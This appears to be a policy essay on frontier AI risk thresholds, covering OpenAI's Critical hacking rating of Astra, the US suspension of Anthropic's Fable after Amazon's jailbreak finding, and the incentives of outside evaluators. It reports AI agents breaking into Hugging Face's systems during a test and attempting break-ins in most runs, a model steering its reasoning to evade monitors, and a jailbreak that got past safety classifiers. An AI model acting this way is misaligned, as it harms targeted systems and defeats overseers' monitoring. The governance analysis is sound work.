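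OpenAI later took a similar approach to hacking. Its models' score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026.

### How OpenAI applied its Critical threshold

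On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company acted on that basis alone when it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, monitored the model whenever it acted as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and outside organisations to test it.

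OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the evidence about Astra and an incident in which different OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. The pause therefore can't be credited to the capability threshold alone.

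By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, based on evidence described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also found its own way to break out of a well-protected browser and to take full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

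OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The Critical rating led to a general release in which OpenAI limited only the most advanced hacking features, at first to a small group of testers.

The case for the release rested on safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get forbidden hacking help from it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate alone could not justify the release, because if attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts.

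OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might attack something without being asked. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded them when testers told it to. There is no published formula for how OpenAI weighed the absence of break-in attempts against the less dependable monitoring.

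It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Its framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version specifies no such standard, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026. Meanwhile, some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, and a large training run for future versions resumed on 28 August.

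OpenAI can reply that it put the new controls in place before it confirmed the rating, and that these controls were the missing standard. But it also says it treats a model as over the threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it, which would date the crossing to 7 August. An outsider can't settle the question by comparing the controls with the framework, because the framework doesn't specify what the controls should have been.

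Later decisions show even more clearly that the rating does not determine the response. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released this specialised hacking model only to a small group of vetted customers. Astra had the same rating, but OpenAI released it to the general public. OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had already released a model at its highest level for hacking, so a rating on that scale could hardly have been the deciding factor.

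OpenAI has since moved towards judging the whole safety argument for each model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. They would do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which aviation and nuclear power already use. A safety case can cover alignment and monitoring as well as ability, but it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

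### Would the same evidence have crossed another developer's line?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A model at CB-1 would probably also be High under OpenAI's framework, because a model that significantly helps people with basic training make and use a catastrophic weapon must also give a novice meaningful help with making one. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, and help that goes beyond today's tools would also go beyond those.

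A model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Anthropic's, which requires the potential for catastrophe. For example, the model might help a novice make a known chemical weapon that could kill a few dozen people.

The upper thresholds are further apart. CB-2 concerns weapons that could cause much worse harm than past catastrophes, while OpenAI's Critical level includes a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones, such as anthrax or smallpox. The Critical level also covers a model that could make a known biological threat by controlling laboratory equipment, with no human involved. A model could do that without coming near CB-2, so Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 doesn't establish whether OpenAI would have rated it Critical.

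Astra's hacking results are just as hard to apply to other companies' thresholds. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no formal threshold for hacking. Meta's 2025 framework covers break-ins to whole company networks, and an attack on a browser or an operating system is only part of such a break-in. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how much harm the ability adds. The results that OpenAI published don't show how these three companies would have rated Astra, though it might well have alarmed all of them.

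Even a shared test might not solve this. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on AI capability based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories. The values also don't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

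The perplexities of two models are not directly comparable if the models divide text into different pieces. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to each correct piece. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole passage, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has one of 10^(100/150), or about 4.6. The second looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Laboratories could correct for this by agreeing on a unit, such as the character, but they would also need to use the same texts and make sure that no model had trained on them.

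### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds?

All these thresholds are mainly capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

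Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000.

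Risk thresholds can be used to check whether a capability threshold is in the right place. In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, a government decides that releasing a model may add at most 0.1% to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. It expects ten serious attempts a year.

1. Without safeguards, the model would help in all ten attempts. If its help raises each attempt's chance of success by u, the added risk is about 10 × u. To stay within 0.1%, u must be no more than 1 in 10,000.
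2. With safeguards that fail 5% of the time, the model would help in only one attempt in 20. The added risk is about 10 × 0.05 × u, so u can be as high as 1 in 500.
3. The developer therefore needs safeguards once u passes 1 in 10,000, and should not release the model even with these safeguards once u passes 1 in 500.

The government has turned one limit on risk into two capability thresholds, much like High and Critical, and anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. But nobody knows how many serious attempts there are each year, and if there were 100 instead of ten, both thresholds would have to be ten times lower.

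Koessler and colleagues consider this unreliability the main drawback of risk thresholds. The UK's two nuclear limits differ by a factor of 100, while the median estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical groups stayed a factor of about 167 apart. If assessors of one AI model disagreed that much, some could place its risk above the upper nuclear limit while others placed it below the lower one.

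There are other objections to numerical limits. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate of its risk, and a numerical limit strengthens that reason. AI also has so many uses that it is hard to add up all its harms, let alone compare them with its benefits. And somebody has to decide how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for those benefits, which companies might prefer not to do in public.

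On the other hand, a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide that a risk is acceptable because it has already built the model. It also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently, instead of spending heavily to remove a small biological risk while ignoring a larger hacking risk. And it leaves the choice of safeguards open, whereas a rule that ties a capability to particular safeguards may lock in measures that turn out to be poor.

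The objection about deciding what is acceptable seems to me the weakest reason to prefer capability thresholds, because a capability threshold also implies an answer but leaves it unstated.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows legal definitions, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Yet both describe dangerous biological and hacking abilities in almost the same way. If OpenAI had derived these descriptions from a fixed limit on risk, such different definitions of harm would probably have led to different capability thresholds.

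As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If risk estimates improve, companies should use the risk thresholds more directly. The researchers also think regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Relying mainly on capability thresholds is sensible while risk estimates are so poor, but a capability threshold derived from a bad estimate can look more certain than it is.

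### Acceptance criteria and safety margins in the EU Code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. Developers that sign it must divide each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and may also use estimates of risk to define the tiers. They must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if it is. The Code doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so two developers can set very different limits and both comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

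Signatories must also leave a safety margin to allow for abilities that emerge after testing, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that work less well than expected.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 70 on some test, and measured scores have a standard error of 5 points. A developer that wants no more than a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true score is above 70 should act at a measured score of about 62 (70 − 1.645 × 5), if it has no other information. If it also expects users to add 4 points after release by finding better ways to use the model, it should act at about 58, which is a margin of 12 points. A developer with a more precise test could safely use a smaller margin, so two developers with the same margin aren't necessarily equally cautious.

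OpenAI cites its treatment of models it can't clear as an example of such a margin. This is a reasonable way to allow for uncertainty, but the size of the margin depends on what "rule out" means. A developer that considers an ability ruled out at a probability of 10% has a much smaller margin than one that requires 1%, and OpenAI publishes no figure.

When OpenAI published the legal document in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents can therefore change at different times, and a reader needs both to know what the company has promised.

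### Measuring risk against competitors

A developer can ask how much risk its model adds to a world without AI, one with the tools of some fixed year, or one that already contains its competitors' models. The last baseline changes whenever a competitor releases a model.

OpenAI uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. To decide whether a model reaches the High threshold for biological weapons, it compares the model with the tools of 2021, so later AI models don't make the threshold harder to reach. But when it judges whether its safeguards are adequate, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what the competitor has done and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change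 and remain more protective than the competitor.

There is a good argument for this, since withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can use an equally capable one. But if several developers reason this way, the overall result can be one that none of them would accept.

In a hypothetical case, the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack is 1% if neither of two developers releases a model, 5% if one does, and 5.5% if both do. Each developer expects the other to go ahead, so each concludes that its own release adds only half a percentage point. Both release, and the risk rises by 4.5 points. An absolute limit of 2% would have ruled out both releases, but only if it applied to both developers.

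Risk can also rise gradually. If each new model adds half a percentage point to the risk from those already available, and each developer considers that increase acceptable, ten releases will raise the risk from 1% to 6%.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor limits this problem. If two developers both made that promise, neither could weaken its safeguards below the other's, so they couldn't lead each other to keep lowering them. A third developer without such a promise could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk would prevent this only if OpenAI counted the combined effect of several small increases in risk.

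Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its February 2026 policy, it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

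That could be true, but it makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest. If three developers are equally advanced and all have this policy, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their models are. The developers may also disagree about who is ahead, since they can't easily compare their models. Anthropic remains free to pause, and its later six-week delay to early training shows that it is willing to slow down. But the delay was voluntary, and an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy.

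InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its pauses had hurt its competitive position and that it had to decide whether to pause without knowing if other laboratories applied comparable standards.

### How much do the frameworks commit developers to?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

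The researchers also calculated the score a developer would get if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, was 54% overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

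Most developers could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. For example, seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. Copying would help least with analysing and evaluating risks, the part of governance that includes thresholds. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

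Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers avoided firm commitments on major decisions, saying, for example, that they "may consider" pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. OpenAI's handling of Astra a year later fits this conclusion, because the framework prompted the company to act early but gave outsiders little basis for judging whether it had done enough.

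The scores measure what developers wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The researchers checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and acknowledged that scoring involved subjective judgement. They all did the work at SaferAI, which had proposed the standard they used. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so neither company's score describes its current commitments.

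Some of the gaps will take longer to close than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems that lack scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. Estimating catastrophic risk reliably is a problem of the first kind. Much of the vague wording could be fixed sooner. OpenAI could name a baseline year for hacking, as it already does for biological weapons, and any developer could say how unlikely a dangerous ability must be before it rules that ability out.

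## What happens today when an outside evaluator reports a dangerous capability?

An outside evaluator that finds a dangerous capability can usually only report it, and the developer then decides whether to restrict the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar arrangement, in which developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and outside evaluators help confirm that the developers' tests measure what they should. Governments seldom intervene. In June 2026, however, a finding by Amazon's researchers led the US government to act against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days, although Anthropic thought the finding showed very little.

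### How often do developers respond in public?

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to find out what developers do with outside evaluators' findings. They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed them down.

| Stage | Number |
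| --- | --- |
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Separate findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific public response from the company | 154 |

A finding counted as adverse if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access limit, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings (14%) had such a response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

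A missing response doesn't prove that a company did nothing. The company may have fixed the problem quietly, since describing a new safeguard in detail can help people get around it, or announced the fix without saying who found the problem. It may also have thought the test was invalid. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, a poor way to test a system that can act by itself. But even a company that published a careful explanation of why a finding was harmless would count as not having responded, because only mitigations count as responses.

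The 14% is the share of findings that companies fixed, multiplied by the share of those fixes that they announced and linked to the finding. If companies announced and linked half of their fixes, they fixed about 28% of the findings, and if they did so for one fix in five, they fixed about 70%. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, and the Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of a consistent response. Their sample may also leave out some of the most useful evaluations, because when an evaluator tests a model privately and the developer fixes the problem before release, there may never be an adverse report to count.

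The figures are also weak evidence of how high developers' thresholds for action are. A finding can be significant and still leave the probability of serious harm below the level at which a reasonable developer would withhold a model. But an outsider can't distinguish a developer that considered a finding and judged the risk acceptable from one that ignored it. A short published explanation would often be enough to tell them apart, even if the developer changed nothing in response to the finding.

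### Amazon's finding and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help.

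Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had worked with Anthropic to test those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected.

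Within days, Amazon's researchers found a narrower way past the safeguards. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding reached the government almost by accident. Amazon reported it to Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

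On 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A few hours later, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it complied by cutting off all users that night. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

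### Why did Anthropic and the government disagree?

Anthropic and the government largely agreed about what Fable had done but disagreed about what it meant. Officials said the technique unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that Fable had done only routine defensive work, which its classifiers normally blocked out of caution. In Anthropic's tests of other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These results support Anthropic's reading, although the company ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

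Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, also read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask. Moussouris doesn't work for Anthropic, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she is not quite as independent as an expert picked by both sides.

The two sides could have disagreed even with the same threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic and an official both start with a 5% probability that Fable's safeguards have a serious hole, and that both would suspend the model above 10%. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it might expect testers to find a minor one 80% of the time if the safeguards are sound and 95% of the time if they aren't. Amazon's finding would raise Anthropic's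 estimate only to about 6%. An official who accepted the 95% figure but thought testers would find such a jailbreak in sound safeguards only 20% of the time would raise the estimate to 20% and suspend the model.

Anthropic and the officials also seem to have used different baselines. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak let people do that they couldn't already do with publicly available models. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider those other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If the concern was how well safeguards blocked access to Mythos-level abilities, a successful bypass was worrying even when it produced nothing new.

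The finding was probably not the only reason for the order. Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months over military uses of Claude, and officials had lost trust in how Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials already close to their threshold would have needed little new evidence to cross it. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

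Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more harmless coding requests. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That agreement doesn't show the order was a mistake, because strong safeguards can still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

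The commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

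The government took a softer approach to OpenAI. While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI did so, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company could reasonably treat such a request as an order.

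### Who can compel a restriction?

No outside evaluator can order a developer to withhold a model, so a finding has legal force only if a body with the power to act accepts it. The table lists the main bodies and arrangements.

| Body or arrangement | What it can do after a finding | Can it compel a restriction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Evaluate the model and demand that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it | Yes, in the EU |
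| US Commerce Department | Require a licence for foreign nationals to use the model | Yes, but on disputed legal grounds |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and advise | No |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Test models that developers volunteer and advise | No |
| California's SB 53, and similar laws in New York and Illinois | Require developers to disclose how they manage risks | These laws rely mainly on disclosure |
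| White House accord of September 2026 | Rely on the companies' promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | No |

The European Commission has the clearest powers to act. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a scientific panel can alert it to a model that may pose a risk across the EU. If a developer refuses the Commission's request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An outside evaluator can therefore report a worrying result to the Commission, but the Commission still has to decide whether the result justifies action.

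The American power is less secure. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the Fable letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The order was also an odd way to deal with a dangerous model, since it would have allowed any American to keep using Fable. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that checked its users' nationality could have kept the model available to most of its US customers.

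Government institutes do much of the testing but don't decide how to respond to the results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The US centre has a similar role. A June 2026 presidential order set up a framework for giving the US government early access to advanced models, but participation is voluntary.

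According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check what they say. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks these rules, but the law gives no official a general power to block a dangerous model. Singer and his colleagues defend this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, since acting too early could entrench bad policies. They also say the law should not be the last step. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

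Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House accord in September 2026. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. Huo reports that the accord signalled there would be no government regulation for now. A company could therefore reject its auditor's advice without breaking any law.

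A contract could bind a developer more tightly than a pledge. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes giving an outside body a contractual power to stop a laboratory's work, with investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers making this supervision a condition of doing business. But the paper concedes that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a laboratory that faces a stop after years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. The paper concludes that the most powerful systems will eventually need statutory licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

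Most of these arrangements let a developer go ahead unless someone shows that its model is dangerous. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because evaluators admit that their tests can't establish that a system is safe. The argument is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, since the developer can then go ahead by default. OpenAI has partly reversed the burden by treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out, but it did so voluntarily. If a general rule strictly required developers to prove safety, probably no frontier model could meet it with present methods.

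### What embedded evaluators asked for

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving evaluators much the same access as employees to internal systems, staff and documents, typically while they work in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. It later investigated the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face during a test. That incident happened inside the company before any release, so an evaluator that saw only the finished product could hardly have studied it.

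In September 2026, after several companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.
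2. Each developer should embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and should allow and encourage them to share where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their results after a time-limited process for removing sensitive information.
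4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The fourth condition addresses an old problem. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers and that company policies often discouraged their work.

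The freedom to publish disagreements would be especially useful if evaluators and developers also published their estimates of the risk. Readers could then see whether the two sides disagreed about the size of the risk or only about how much risk to accept. With Fable, the public learned about the disagreement from company statements and anonymous officials, and neither source gave a probability.

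The letter does not ask for the power to block a release, and it describes embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight. Many of the signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if companies accepted the conditions. Others, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less to gain. The letter also cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use.

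### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an evaluation also need to know how far to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The levels rate the audit, so a higher level means its conclusions deserve more confidence, whether reassuring or alarming.

Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The researchers recommend this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

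An audit's level should affect how much a clean report reassures people. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and two audits each raise false alarms on 10% of safe models. The weaker audit misses 40% of dangerous models, so a clean report from it lowers the probability of danger to about 4.7%. The stronger audit misses only 10%, so its clean report lowers the probability to about 1.2%. An assessor with a threshold for action of 3% should accept the stronger report but not the weaker one, even if their wording is identical.

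Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because a change to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic audits with reviews after major releases and incidents. Auditors would have to let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

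An embedded evaluator may see far more than an outside tester and still produce a noisy estimate. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told Huo that results vary more when evaluators test whole systems and groups of interacting agents than when they test a single model.

### Payment, access and selection

Developers hire many of the evaluators that people call "third-party". *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls this second-party evaluation and reserves "third-party" for independent evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results, because developers hold the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs.

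A developer can also decide for itself how serious an outside finding is. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind paid outside evaluators for their time and received all their analyses and raw data. The company's own experts then rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports, so the company chose the cut-off for what counted as serious. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers, which makes it hard for anyone to ask whether they agreed with its conclusions.

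Payment can raise an evaluator's threshold even if the evaluator is honest about the facts. An evaluator that considers a miss 9 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold for action of 10%. If saying "restrict" would also lose it future contracts, and it considers that loss as bad as one false alarm, it should say "restrict" only when 9p > (1 − p) + 1, where p is the probability of danger. This raises its threshold to 20%. If it considers the loss twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 30%. An evaluator that gains attention or donations from alarming findings has the opposite incentive, and its threshold may fall below 10%.

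Banning payments that depend on the findings removes only part of this pressure, because an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still hope for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose other measures, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit.

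Limited access mainly reduces an evaluator's skill, which should make it readier to warn if it thinks missing a danger would be very harmful. But an evaluator that reports only what it can demonstrate will warn less often when it has less access, and people may take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. An evaluator should therefore say which dangers it could not check.

A developer that chooses which reports to publish can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest and has the right threshold. If it hires three evaluators and publishes only the most reassuring report, the public will see a warning only when all three evaluators give one. The developer has in effect adopted the unanimity rule. If the three evaluators are independent and each misses 20% of dangerous models, the public will get no warning about 48.8% of them. Publishing all three reports would prevent this, so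 who controls publication may matter more than who pays the evaluators.

We don't know how strongly these influences affect real evaluators. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, yet it reported a finding that led to the suspension of Anthropic's best models, though Amazon's chief executive may not have expected that result. Amazon could also risk upsetting a business partner and could speak directly to the White House. Both are harder for a small evaluator that depends on developers for income and access.

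## How could a shared rule for restricting an AI model be built?

Evaluators, developers and governments could agree on a rule for restricting AI models before anyone tests a particular model. They would have to settle which harm counts, what evidence everyone reviews, how much risk is too much and what happens when evaluators disagree. Governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul set a goal of defining when the risks of frontier AI become severe, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no set of thresholds that everyone accepted.

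*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing a shared rule for restricting AI models. It proposes a common minimum threshold for each danger and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it, though companies could set stricter thresholds. Reaching the minimum would bring closer scrutiny but would not by itself decide whether a developer could release the model, so evaluators would still have to agree on much more to have a shared rule for restriction.

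### The harm covered

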